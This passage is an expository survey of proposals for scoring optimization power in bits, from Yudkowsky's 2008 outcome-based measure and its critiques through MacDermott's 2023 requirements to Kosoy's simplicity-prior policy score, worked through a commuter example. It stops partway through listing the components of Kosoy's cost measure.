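# Optimization power in bits and agency scores that rank a policy against random policies

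## Outcomes, policies, simplicity priors and bits

An optimizer is anything that pushes events towards results that rank high in some order of preference. Examples include a person with a plan, a chess program and natural selection. A good result may be due to an optimizer, to luck, or to a task so easy that almost anything would have worked. To measure the optimizer's share, one can count the outcomes at least as good as the actual one, or the ways of acting that would have done at least as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, proposed counting outcomes in 2008. From 2020, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposed counting ways of acting, with more weight on the simple ones.

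### A small decision problem

A commuter reads a weather forecast each morning, then walks to work or takes the bus. The forecast predicts rain on half of all mornings and dry weather on the rest, and it is right four times in five. Her trip can be a dry walk, a bus ride or a wet walk. Each is an *outcome*, a final state of the world or a whole course of events that someone can rank. Her *preference ordering* puts the dry walk first, the bus second and the wet walk last.

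A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome. Suppose the dry walk has utility 10, the bus 6 and the wet walk 0. The *expected utility* of a way of acting is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every history of actions and observations. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021), a paper on reinforcement learning, uses the same definition. On a single morning the history contains nothing except the forecast, so the commuter has four policies that leave nothing to chance:

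| Policy | If the forecast is dry | If the forecast is rain | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecast | walk | bus | 7 |
| Always take the bus | bus | bus | 6 |
| Always walk | walk | walk | 5 |
| Defy the forecast | bus | walk | 4 |

The expected utility of 7 is the average of 8 and 6. When the forecast is dry, she walks and stays dry with probability 0.8, which is worth 8 on average. Otherwise she takes the bus, which is worth 6. Ignoring the forecast and tossing a fair coin is also a policy, with an expected utility of 5.5.

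A bad policy can lead to a good outcome. A commuter who goes against the forecast and walks when it predicts rain still stays dry one time in five. On those days she gets the best possible outcome while following the worst policy in the table.

To compare policies, she needs more than a preference ordering. Suppose the bus were worth 4 instead of 6. The three outcomes would keep their order, but always walking (5) would now beat always taking the bus (4). Yudkowsky made the general point in *Optimization* (2008) that judging a mind's plans under uncertainty requires a utility function. Given one, we can ask how many possible plans have expected utility at least as high as that of the mind's own plan. The utility numbers are partly a matter of convention. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) explains that multiplying them all by a positive constant, or adding the same constant to each,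 doesn't change any choice between gambles.

The *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation after each history. Here it consists of the weather and the forecaster. The commuter may be unsure which environment she is in, and a *world prior*, written ζ, represents this uncertainty as a probability distribution over environments. Suppose she gives equal probability to the forecaster described above and to one who guesses. Following the forecast has an expected utility of 7 with the first and 5.5 with the second, so its expected utility under her world prior is 6.25. Taking the bus has an expected utility of 6 in either case.

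### Tail probabilities and bits

Whether a result is impressive depends on what would have happened without an optimizer. A *baseline* is a probability distribution over outcomes or policies that represents this absence of optimization. Statisticians call the probability of a result at least this good under the baseline a *tail probability*, because it adds up everything from the actual result to the top end of the distribution. If the baseline picks one of the commuter's four policies with equal chances, following the forecast has a tail probability of 1/4. Always taking the bus has a tail probability of 2/4, since one other policy does better and the policy itself counts too.

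The words "or better" matter because the probability of an exact sequence cannot separate a lucky run from an ordinary one. Any particular sequence of thirty coin flips has the same probability, about one in a billion. If someone prefers more heads to fewer, thirty heads still has a tail probability of about one in a billion, but fifteen heads has one of about 0.57, because more than half of all sequences contain at least fifteen.

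Taking minus the base-two logarithm of a tail probability converts it to *bits*, which are easier to read when the probability is very small. One chance in 2 is 1 bit, one in 1,024 is 10 bits, and one in a million is about 20 bits. Each extra bit halves the probability. Following the forecast scores 2 bits against the four-policy baseline, and always taking the bus scores 1. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives a similar example for outcomes, in which the second best of eight scores 2 bits. When the alternatives are equally likely, their number caps the score, so no policy can score more than 2 bits against a baseline of four.

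Bits add across independent tasks because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If the probability of doing at least as well by chance is 1/32 on each of two unrelated tasks, the probability of doing so on both is 1/1,024. Each result is therefore worth 5 bits, and the two together are worth 10.

The bits add in this way when the score is based on the chance of doing at least as well on each task separately. They may not add when preferences depend only on a total. For example, suppose two dice both land on five. The chance of rolling at least a five on each die is 1/9, or 3.17 bits, which is exactly twice the score for one five. The chance of rolling a total of at least ten is 1/6, or 2.58 bits, because a four and a six now count as being as good as two fives.

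A high score in bits also doesn't necessarily mean that an optimizer was probably at work. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) compared using tail probabilities as evidence to a familiar mistake with p-values, the tail probabilities reported in significance tests. Suppose any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits is then evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would do at least that well only once in 1,024 tries. To infer an optimizer, we have to compare how probable the actual result is with one and without one. The tail probability covers only the case without an optimizer, and it lumps the actual result together with all the better ones.

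### Kolmogorov complexity

Giving every policy an equal chance is a reasonable baseline when there are four policies, but it works less well for longer problems. If the commuter's problem runs for two days and she learns each evening whether it rained, there are 2 possible histories on the first morning and 16 on the second. A complete rule has to specify a choice for each of these 18 histories, so there are 2 to the power of 18, or 262,144, rules. Most look arbitrary. For example, a rule might respond to a dry forecast one way after a wet Monday and another way after a dry Monday, for no reason. With no limit on the number of days, there are infinitely many policies that a computer could carry out, and no probability distribution can give them all equal probability. A baseline therefore has to give some policies more probability than others, and Kosoy's gives more to simple ones.

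The standard mathematical measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K. The complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of a string of ten thousand 1s, which has very low complexity because a short loop prints it. The digits of π, which look random, also come from a short program.

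Most strings have no such shortcut. Fewer than 2^m programs are shorter than m bits, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one in 1,024 strings of a given length has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself. A typical run of coin flips therefore has a complexity close to its own length.

Grünwald and Vitányi extend the definition from strings to functions. The complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes its value for any given input, to any precision requested. A policy is a function from histories to actions or to probabilities of actions, so it has a complexity too. The policy "follow the forecast" is the same length whether the commuter follows it for a day or a century, while an arbitrary table of responses grows with every history it covers.

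An object's complexity depends on the choice of programming language, but the *invariance theorem* limits how much. Suppose the shortest Java program for some object has 5,000 bits. A LISP program can produce the same object by including a Java compiler written in LISP, followed by the Java program. Its length is 5,000 bits plus the length of the compiler, which is the same for every object. The same argument works in the other direction, so the two complexities never differ by more than a constant that depends only on the two languages.

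The constant hardly matters for large objects, but it can exceed the differences in complexity between small ones. We can design a universal machine that outputs one chosen policy when given the single bit 0, and that responds to a leading 1 by running the rest of the input as an ordinary machine would. On this machine the chosen policy has a complexity of 1 bit, and every other object is at most 1 bit more complex than on the ordinary machine. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore warn that stating the exact complexity of one particular object has little meaning. A claim that one of the commuter's four policies is 3 bits simpler than another would depend on the choice of machine as much as on the policies.

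### The simplicity prior and the coding theorem

A *simplicity prior* gives an object of complexity K a probability of about 2^(−K), so a policy of complexity 30 gets roughly a thousand times the probability of one of complexity 40. Here, ξ denotes the simplicity prior over policies. In *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2004), Grünwald and Vitányi describe this distribution as a rigorous form of Occam's razor, the principle that favours simpler explanations.

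The same distribution arises, near enough, from feeding coin flips to a universal machine. The usual construction admits only *prefix-free* programs, which means that no complete program is the beginning of another. A program of length L then comes up with probability 2 to the power of minus L, and the probabilities of all the programs add up to at most 1. (They add up to less than 1, because some inputs keep the machine running for ever. One can rescale, or accept the missing probability.) The probability of an object x is the sum over every program that produces it:

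m(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p that output x.

The shortest program alone contributes 2 to the power of minus K(x), so m(x) is at least that large. An object might also have a great many longer programs, and one might expect them to raise the total considerably. The *coding theorem*, which Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, uses to relate regulation to compression, rules this out:

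−log₂ m(x) = K(x), up to a constant that depends only on the machine.

So a single object's improbability under the simplicity prior, in bits, equals the length of its shortest description to within that constant.

The theorem does not carry over to sets of objects. Take all the 1,000-bit strings that have no program shorter than 990 bits. By the counting argument, they make up more than 99.9 per cent of strings of that length, and each has a probability of about 2^-990 at most. The set as a whole is far more probable, because a short program can copy the next 1,000 bits of its input, and if coin flips supply those bits, the result nearly always falls in the set. If the copying instruction takes 50 bits, the set has a probability of roughly 2^-50 or more, although its simplest member has a complexity of at least 990. A tail probability over policies is also the probability of a set, which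 contains all the policies that do at least as well as the one being judged. The complexity of the simplest policy in that set is an upper bound on the score in bits, up to the constant, but the true score could be much lower.

No program can compute K for every object. Grünwald and Vitányi prove this by contradiction. If such a program existed, a slightly longer one could take a number n and search for the first integer whose K is at least n. The search program and n together would then describe that integer. The program has a fixed length c, and writing down n takes only about 2 log₂ n bits. If c is 1,000 bits and n is 2,000, the description takes about 1,022 bits, which contradicts the integer's K being at least 2,000.

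The same reasoning shows that no program can compute m(x). If one could, the first string with a probability below some tiny threshold would have a short description and hence a larger probability. We can still approximate K and m from one side by running all programs in parallel and recording which ones halt. This gives upper bounds on K that fall over time and lower bounds on m that rise, but in general we cannot tell how close the current bounds are. Nobody can therefore calculate a score built on the simplicity prior exactly for a real-world policy. Such scores are used in proofs, and in worked examples with a simpler baseline.

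### Regret

Learning theorists usually judge a policy by its *regret*, which is the expected utility of the best available policy minus the policy's own expected utility. When the forecast is right four times in five, the best policy is to follow it, which has an expected utility of 7. Always taking the bus has an expected utility of 6, so its regret is 1. Always walking has a regret of 2, and defying the forecast has a regret of 3.

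A policy's regret depends on what the best policy is allowed to know. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) measures regret against the best *informed* policy, which is chosen with knowledge of the actual environment. Suppose a commuter gives even odds to the forecaster being the good one or the guesser. On her first morning, she can do no better than follow the forecast. An informed policy would take the bus whenever the forecaster was the guesser, and would score half a unit more than she does in that case. Her regret against this policy averages 0.25, even though she has made no mistake. If we instead judge every policy by her own world prior, her regret is zero.

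Some regret may be unavoidable when a policy is compared with one that knows the environment. Leike describes two environments that differ only in which of two actions leads into an inescapable trap. Every policy has regret that grows linearly with time in at least one of them.

*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) mentions a more general notion, regret relative to any chosen baseline policy, which can be negative. For example, following the forecast has a regret of −1 relative to always taking the bus. Policy scores like Kosoy's resemble regret only in that they compare a policy with alternatives. They depend on how probable it is that a random alternative does at least as well, while regret measures how far ahead the best one is. Always taking the bus happens to have a regret of 1 and, against four equally likely policies, a score of 1 bit. Doubling all the utilities raises the regret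 to 2 but leaves the score at 1 bit.

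## 2008 to 2023: Scoring an optimizer by the outcome it reaches

Yudkowsky set out his measure in two blog posts, *Optimization* in September 2008 and *Measuring Optimization Power* that October. To apply it, we need to know what the optimizer prefers and what happened, but not how the optimizer made it happen. The calculation has four steps:

1. Rank all the possible outcomes by the optimizer's preferences.
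2. Put a measure on the outcomes, which means giving each one a weight. If there are finitely many, counting each outcome once may be enough.
3. Add up the weights of all the outcomes that rank at least as high as the actual one, and divide by the total weight.
4. Take minus the base-two logarithm of the result.

If the weights are baseline probabilities, they already add up to 1, and the outcome score of x is

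score(x) = −log₂ (baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as x).

Suppose the commuter's baseline is to ignore the forecast and toss a fair coin. She then has a dry walk with probability 1/4, a bus ride with probability 1/2 and a wet walk with probability 1/4. A dry walk scores 2 bits. A bus ride scores 0.42 bits, since the coin toss leads to an outcome at least as good with probability 3/4. A wet walk, the worst outcome, scores 0 bits because every outcome is at least as good.

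Yudkowsky's example was a Toyota Corolla, which is made of roughly 10^29 atoms. Almost no arrangement of those atoms is a car, and most ways of rearranging just the parts of the air conditioner would make the car worse. The Corolla therefore has a very high score, although a few arrangements would be faster or safer.

The ranking has to be consistent. In evolution, one variant of a gene can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. No consistent ranking puts every variant above the one it displaces, so Yudkowsky doesn't count such a cycle as optimization.

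He also compared the score to entropy, the physical measure of disorder. If a switch determines whether the world survives and nobody knows its position, forcing it into the right position removes one bit of uncertainty about something people care about. The second law of thermodynamics requires a bit of entropy to go somewhere else, perhaps into waste heat, but nobody has preferences about the heat. Disorder relative to a preference ordering can therefore fall even though total physical entropy does not.

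### Surprise, unknown preferences and plans

In one of the ten numbered remarks that follow the definition in the October post, Yudkowsky interpreted the score as how surprised someone would be by the outcome if they believed no optimizer was present. He concluded that highly optimized events are strong evidence of an optimizer. The commenter who compared this to the p-value mistake also said that this inference works if an optimizer would be equally likely to achieve any score. Suppose an optimizer is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100 bits, and the outcomes are fine-grained. A result between 10 and 11 bits has a probability of 1 in 100 with the optimizer and about 1 in 2,000 without it, so the result favours the presence of an optimizer by a factor of about 20.

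All this assumes that we know the optimizer's preferences. Any sequence of thirty coin flips scores 30 bits for a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. The economist Robin Hanson raised the general problem under *Optimization*: we can explain any behaviour as the pursuit of some goal unless we restrict the possible preferences in advance.

Yudkowsky's answer was to count the length of the goal's description. A message describing a series of events may be shorter if it begins by saying what some mind wants and how powerful it is, but only if this shortens the rest of the message by more than its own length. Naming one particular sequence of thirty coin flips as the goal takes about 30 bits, so it saves nothing. Stating a stable preference can shorten the message because one statement helps to predict many events. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he described using up some of the evidence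 to establish that an optimizer exists, some to infer its goal and some to infer its power. The remaining evidence has to fit the resulting predictions well enough to make up for the evidence already used.

Describing a system as having a goal must also predict its behavior better than a simpler description does. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads doesn't improve our predictions. Goals are useful when we can predict where a system will end up but not the steps it will take. For example, an opponent of the chess computer Deep Blue would have found it far easier to predict its victory than its moves.

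The sixth remark returns to scoring plans by their expected utility. Yudkowsky added that the judge must know a plan's probable consequences, perhaps from a better vantage point than the planner's or from repeated measurement. The score then reflects how improbably high the plan's expected utility is, relative to a measure over all possible plans. This is effectively a policy score, but Yudkowsky didn't specify a measure over plans or work through an example, and attempts to repair his definition up to 2023 mostly continued to score outcomes.

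In the September post, he had already noted one difficulty with scoring plans. The judge has to compute expected utilities from her own beliefs, so if the mind she is judging knows more than she does, its best plan may look mediocre to her, and she will underestimate its power. The main sign of this would be that the mind's plans keep yielding more utility, on average, than she expected.

### The size of the space, effort and wealth

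Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on both posts, objected that the score mostly reflects the size of the space of possibilities. In a later example, a machine that prefers smaller numbers prints 0. If numbers can have up to ten digits, the machine scores about 33 bits. With twenty digits it scores about 66, although its task is no harder. Tyler added that many spaces have no upper limit. Someone looking for the shortest program that does a job, for example, has infinitely many programs to count.

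This objection applies to giving every outcome the same weight, but Yudkowsky's definition allows other measures. One reply in the comments proposed the Solomonoff prior, or simplicity prior. Under that prior, 0 is one of the most probable outputs however many digits the printer has, so printing it scores few bits.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued that the share of good outcomes doesn't determine how hard they are to find. A tiny target in a huge space is easy to hit if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space may be practically impossible to find without such a slope. Under the October post, a commenter named Toby compared two tasks that each require an output of 10 million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same, so only two strings qualify and success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the bits must form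 a music file of a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, even though this task is much harder than the first, which a few lines of code can solve.

Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to someone who sees the pattern. For a searcher that tried strings at random and learned only whether each one worked, it would be the harder task. He distinguished how difficult a problem feels from the optimization power that goes into solving it. Deep Blue's programmers did their work once and could then win any number of games by pressing a button. In his view, Deep Blue still exerts optimization power in every game, so we should compare Kasparov, the champion it defeated, with the machine rather than its programmers.

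Legg was not persuaded. Yudkowsky had offered the score as a measure of a mind's power, but a very simple algorithm on modest hardware can get an enormous score if the problem suits it. Yudkowsky's reply defends the definition but undermines this use of it, because a high score alone doesn't show that a mind would do well on other problems.

The same dispute came up under Stuart Armstrong's post *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). A commenter compared subtraction with finding truth values that satisfy a logical formula, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. We can choose examples of the two problems that a random guess is equally likely to solve. A pocket calculator that subtracts then gets the same score as a machine that could solve a vast range of hard problems.

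Tyler also complained that the score leaves out the number of attempts, the time and the computing resources. If these don't matter, the best algorithm is usually one that tries everything. Yudkowsky had a separate term for what Tyler wanted, *intelligence*, which he defined as efficient optimization. He suggested measuring it by dividing optimization power by the resources used. In the 2012 discussion, another commenter argued that the score already includes resources indirectly, because a system that is still searching when its time runs out has achieved nothing and scores zero. This works only if we score a whole system, with its hardware and its deadline, because an algorithm on its own has no single score.

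Hanson asked what distinguished optimization power from wealth, which also helps people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't equate intelligence with bits in an arbitrary domain, and that he would take up the question in his next post. Another commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can then achieve far more than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent. The outcome score measures the combined effect of the man and his money. More ambitious preferences also allow a higher score. An AI that only wants one coin not to land heads can score no more than about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and builds a structure around a star to power its checks that the coin is gone.

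Writers on AI continued to use the term "optimization power" without agreeing on a formula. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) describes searching Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for a definition. The closest passage relates optimization power to a system's rate of improvement and its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. The post dismisses this as a tautology that defines one vague term using others.

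### A world without the optimizer

The score depends on what would have happened without the optimizer, which is not obvious how to describe. Armstrong asked what exactly counts as a random try. In June 2012 he also pointed out that if outcomes are complete final states of the world, they include whether the optimizer exists. The baseline then excludes the actual outcome, because it covers only worlds without the optimizer. We can compare them only by treating two worlds as the same "apart from" the optimizer, but a powerful optimizer may have changed almost everything.

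Alex Altair ran into a similar problem that November in *Mathematical measures of optimization power*. He could write the score as an integral over possible world states, but he couldn't say how to construct the world "in the absence of" the optimizer. For example, he asked whether the matter that makes up the optimizer should still be there.

Counting possible outcomes without a baseline gives strange results. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which Matt MacDermott and a co-author published in May 2023, imagined a preference for the laws of physics to hold over a huge number of ways of breaking them. If each way counts as one outcome, anything at all scores highly. If the baseline is what would have happened anyway, the score is zero.

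The same comment thread includes an argument about whether such a baseline describes the world or only somebody's beliefs about it. Garrett Baker objected that the more we understand an optimizer, the less its results surprise us, so with full knowledge nothing should count as an optimizer. A reply used the example of a robot that tidies a room. If its owner believes the room would be tidy with probability 1/2,048 without the robot, the score is 11 bits when the robot tidies it. Her uncertainty concerns the room without the robot, so learning exactly how the robot works doesn't reduce the score. If she became more certain that the room would otherwise have stayed untidy, the score would rise. An experiment can replace the hypothetical comparison, by setting up the same messy room twice and leaving the robot out the second time.

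That answer works for a robot that we can carry out of the room, but other cases are harder. In his essay *Meaning and Agency* (2023), which a commenter quoted under MacDermott's second post on the subject, Abram Demski considered Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict the turns, but he expects to reach the airport whichever ones his friend takes. A natural baseline, in which the friend turns at random at each junction, therefore doesn't match what he believes. To construct the baseline, he has to forget that the driver has a goal and keep everything else he knows. Demski suspected that any general procedure for doing this would first have to detect the agent. If so, we can use the score only to check an agent that we have already found.

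The random turns in this example are a baseline over ways of driving. They produce a distribution over destinations by varying the driver's choices while the roads and the car stay the same.

### Actions with uncertain results

An outcome score applies to one result, but most actions have several possible results. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* considered a machine that works on a puzzle with eight positions. It ranks one position first, another second, and the other six equal last. It scores 3 bits when it reaches the best position and 2 when it reaches the second best. Adding up the scores from separate runs makes the machine seem more powerful every time we use it, while a single run may go unusually badly. The commenter suggested averaging the score over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

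MacDermott and his co-author used the same average. In their set-up, someone chooses an action a, which leads to each outcome x with probability pₐ(x). A *default distribution* p, their name for the baseline, describes what to expect if she does nothing or takes some default action. The score of an action is

score(a) = Σ pₐ(x) · score(x), over all outcomes x.

Armstrong had found a problem with averages like this in 2012. If there are eight equally likely outcomes with utilities from 0 to 7, the best scores 3 bits, the one with utility 6 scores 2, and the one with utility 4 scores 1. An even chance of utility 7 or 4 therefore scores 2 bits on average, the same as a certain 6. If the best outcome's utility rises from 7 to ten trillion, the gamble becomes vastly better than the certain 6, but both still score 2 bits because the order of the outcomes hasn't changed. Treating the score as an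 entropy doesn't help, because we would have to add 1 bit for the uncertainty between the two results, and the gamble would then score 3 bits, the same as getting the best outcome for certain.

An obvious response is to use the utilities in the formula. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives an intuitive reason for doing so: reaching the second best of three outcomes seems more impressive when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. The formula must not depend on the arbitrary zero and unit of the utility scale, however. MacDermott and his co-author therefore measured each utility from that of the worst outcome, w, and replaced the share of probability with a share of expected utility:

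score(x) = −log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)), over outcomes y at least as good as x, divided by the same sum over all outcomes ].

Changing the zero or the unit of utility doesn't change this score, but adding an irrelevant outcome can change it. Suppose we add an outcome that is far worse than the others and has no chance of happening, with or without the action. Almost all of the expected utility above the worst case now comes from avoiding that outcome, which every possible result does, so the fraction in the brackets approaches 1 and the score approaches zero.

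They also examined a construction by John Wentworth, who turned a utility function into a probability distribution q, with q(x) proportional to 2 to the power of u(x). Maximizing expected utility is then equivalent to minimizing the average number of bits needed to describe the results with a code designed for q. They found that the number of bits by which one action beats another is just the difference in expected utility. For the commuter, following the forecast would beat taking the bus by 1 bit, or by 2 bits if her utilities were doubled.

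In 2012, Altair had tried scoring an optimizer by how fast expected utility changes. He wanted the score to be positive when expected utility was rising, and a constant positive score to mean exponential growth. Dividing the rate of change by the absolute value of current expected utility meets both conditions, but the ratio changes if we add 100 to every utility.

By 2023 Altair had come to think that the search for utilities was a mistake. In the comments, he defined optimization as movement up an ordering, which requires no utilities. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce error, needs only the direction that reduces error. An agent that chooses between gambles needs utilities, as the commuter does when she compares policies. If Altair is right, Yudkowsky's original score is less deficient than it looks for judging results, but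 judging choices calls for something closer to the sixth remark.

### Six requirements and an impossibility result

In August 2023, MacDermott and his co-author turned from proposing formulas to asking what any formula should satisfy. *Optimisation Measures* lists six formal requirements for a score that depends on the baseline p, the action's distribution pₐ and the utility function u:

1. *Continuity.* The score is a continuous function of p, pₐ and u.
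2. *Invariance under positive scaling.* Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
3. *Invariance under translation.* Adding the same number to all utilities doesn't change the score.
4. *Zero for unchanged expected utility.* An action with the same expected utility as the baseline scores zero.
5. *Strict monotonicity.* An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
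6. *Convex-linearity.* If an action amounts to choosing between two others at random, its score is the corresponding average of theirs.

A seventh, informal requirement is that the score should be "interesting and not weird". It should provide information that expected utility alone does not, and it should not collapse when someone adds an irrelevant outcome.

The main result is that the six formal requirements leave little except expected utility. The proof in *Optimisation Measures* runs as follows. Convex-linearity means that the score of an action is the average of some number f(x) attached to each outcome. This number can depend on the baseline and the utility function, but not on the action. By considering actions that lead to a single outcome for certain, we can see that f(x) must stay the same when we rescale or shift the utilities. For a given baseline, f is therefore itself a function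 from outcomes to numbers, just as a utility function is. By strict monotonicity, averages of f rank all actions in the same order as averages of u. The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which underlies expected utility theory, says that two functions can do this only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The requirement about unchanged expected utility then fixes the constant, which leaves

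score(a) = (expected utility of a − expected utility of the baseline) / s,

where s is a positive scale factor that can depend on the baseline and the utility function, but not on the action.

This becomes an impossibility result only when the seventh requirement is added. MacDermott and his co-author call it moderately strong evidence, because a subtle choice of s might still produce something interesting. Taken literally, the other six requirements also conflict with one another. If we multiply all the utilities by positive numbers that approach zero, the score never changes, by the second requirement. But in the limit all the utilities are zero, so every action has the same expected utility as the baseline and scores zero. Continuity would then force every original score to be zero, which violates strict monotonicity. To avoid this, we have to exclude utility functions that give every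 outcome the same value.

With that exclusion, we can divide by the gap in utility between the best and worst outcomes. But adding an impossible, terrible outcome would widen the gap and shrink the score, the same kind of problem as before. A commenter on the May post had proposed two scale factors that avoid this. One is the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, which expresses the improvement in standard deviations. The other is the baseline's shortfall from the maximum utility, which gives the baseline a score of 0 and the best possible result a score of 1. This second score is closely related to regret, since it equals 1 minus the fraction of the shortfall that remains. Both scores are reasonable ways to report expected utility, but neither measures in bits how rare a result is.

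### Garrabrant's proposal and the other formulas compared

*Optimisation Measures* also contains a proposal by Scott Garrabrant that gives up convex-linearity. It starts with the *disturbance* that an action causes, a measure of how much the action changes the world regardless of anyone's goals. The score is the least disturbance that would be enough to do at least as well. MacDermott and his co-author measured disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

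score(a) = minimum of D(p ‖ p′), over distributions p′ with expected utility at least as high as that of pₐ.

An action that changes a lot for little benefit gets a low score, since a smaller change would have achieved the same benefit. This formula gives zero to every action that makes things worse, so the full score adds a negative part for such actions, which measures the least disturbance that would restore the baseline's expected utility.

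The example used to show that Yudkowsky's score violates strict monotonicity is a good test for all the formulas. Three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, and the baseline makes them equally likely, so its expected utility is 2.33. One action always leads to the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 3. The other gives an even chance of the worst and best outcomes, so its expected utility is 2.

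| Score | Middle outcome for certain | Even chance of worst or best | Requirements it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's, averaged | 0.58 bits | 0.79 bits | continuity, zero, monotonicity |
| Share of expected utility | 0 bits | 0.40 bits | continuity, zero, monotonicity |
| Altair's, as a proportional gain | 0.29 | −0.14 | translation |
| Gain divided by the range of utilities | 0.17 | −0.08 | none of the six |
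| Garrabrant's, with the negative part | 0.14 bits | −0.02 bits | convex-linearity |

Yudkowsky's averaged score favours the gamble, although the gamble is worse than doing nothing. Doing nothing also scores 0.72 bits, more than the action that leads to the middle outcome for certain, because chance sometimes produces a good result and the average includes it. If there are many outcomes and ties are rare, the baseline's average score is about 1.44 bits. This makes little difference when an optimizer scores thousands of bits, but it matters a lot when we compare optimizers with modest scores.

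The share of expected utility is no better as a measure. Because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the total, the second-worst outcome always scores zero, however good it is.

For Garrabrant's score, the distribution nearest to the baseline with an expected utility of 3 gives the worst, middle and best outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. This distribution disturbs the baseline by only 0.14 bits. The action disturbs it infinitely by the same measure, because it rules out two outcomes that the baseline allows, but most of that disturbance was unnecessary for reaching an expected utility of 3.

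The infinity causes trouble elsewhere. Any action that guarantees the uniquely best outcome scores infinity, because the only distribution that does as well rules out every other outcome. The room-tidying robot's score would rise from 11 bits to infinity, though swapping p and p′ in the divergence would bring it back to exactly 11 bits. Convex-linearity also fails badly. With two equally likely outcomes, doing nothing scores 0 and guaranteeing the better one scores infinity. Choosing between these actions by coin toss makes the better outcome 75 per cent likely but scores only 0.21 bits.

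One commenter questioned the requirements. If a menial job pays more than a successful armed robbery, strict monotonicity gives the job the higher score for someone who wants money, although the robbery may be much harder to pull off. The reply was that we may want to give credit only for useful optimization. The same disagreement arose in 2008, when Legg and Toby wanted a measure of difficulty. MacDermott and his co-author also had doubts. They thought utility might already be the right measure of optimization, or that the right measure might use only orderings, as Altair believed. They also wondered whether a search guided by an analogy with information theory needed a concrete use to test its results against. They stopped there and invited others to continue, suggesting as a next step a requirement for how scores should combine over a sequence of events.

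One commenter on the May post came close to scoring plans. The commenter proposed taking an action's expected utility and finding the probability that the baseline would produce an outcome with at least that much utility. If baseline utilities follow a bell curve and the action's expected utility is one standard deviation above the mean, the probability is about 0.16 and the score about 2.65 bits. This score matches Yudkowsky's only when the action's result is certain, though the commenter accepted a reply saying that the two definitions were the same. In the three-outcome example, the proposal gives both actions 0.58 bits, while Yudkowsky's averaged score gives them 0.58 and 0.79.

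The proposal still compares the average result of an action with single results of the baseline. In his sixth remark, Yudkowsky compares averages with averages by ranking a plan's expected utility among the expected utilities of other plans. Armstrong had tried something similar in 2012, when he ranked a gamble among all possible gambles over the same eight outcomes, using a uniform measure over the gambles. Getting the best outcome for certain beats every other gamble and, as a single point in a continuum, has probability zero, so its score is infinite. Scores grow without limit as gambles approach it. The best plans get finite scores only if the baseline gives them positive probability.

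## 2020: Ranking a policy against simple policies

Yudkowsky's sixth remark in *Measuring Optimization Power* left open which measure over plans to use. Kosoy supplied one in a May 2020 note, though she started from a different problem. She wanted to know whether we can tell that a system is pursuing a goal, and which goal, if we know what it would do in every situation but have no access to its source code or any statement of its aims. She proposed a score called *goal-directed intelligence*, written g, after working out why simpler definitions fail.

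### Every policy is optimal for something

In Kosoy's setting, an agent alternately takes actions and receives observations. A reward function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each history, and utility is the sum of the rewards, with later ones discounted. Under the simplest definition, a policy would be goal-directed if it is optimal for some utility function and some world prior.

Every policy meets this condition. The commuter's policy of defying the forecast is optimal for a utility function that gives her a point whenever she walks after a forecast of rain or takes the bus after a dry one. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* describes the same construction for any agent whose whole policy we know. A strange world prior can also make her policy optimal, even with her ordinary utilities, if it makes her certain that doing anything else leads to a catastrophe.

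These explanations are contrived because the utility function or the prior contains a copy of the policy. Allowing only simple utility functions and priors could exclude them, but a fixed limit, such as 100 bits, would be arbitrary because the choice of universal machine can change complexity by up to a constant. To make the constant unimportant, the definition needs a quantity that can grow without limit.

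Kosoy considered the difference between the complexity of the policy and the complexity of its goal and prior. If a policy takes a million bits to write out, while its goal and prior take a thousand, then a description of the system in terms of its goals and beliefs is much shorter than the policy itself. Philosophers call this kind of description the *intentional stance*.

This attempt seems to fail too. The phrase "the optimal policy for U and ζ" is a description of the policy with length K(U) + K(ζ) plus a constant, so the gap could never be large. Kosoy first concluded that the definition had to include how much computation a policy requires, because an optimal policy may be short to describe but take an enormous amount of computation to carry out.

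### The cost C

Kosoy represented a policy in two stages. A program P runs first and outputs a circuit R. The circuit then chooses the actions. At each step, it takes the latest observation and its own current state, and gives the probabilities of each action and next state. The cost C combines five quantities:

- the length of P in bits
- the size of R, which measures the time needed for each action
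- the depth of R or the logarithm of its number of states, whichever is larger, which measures the memory needed to act
- the time P takes to run
- the memory P uses

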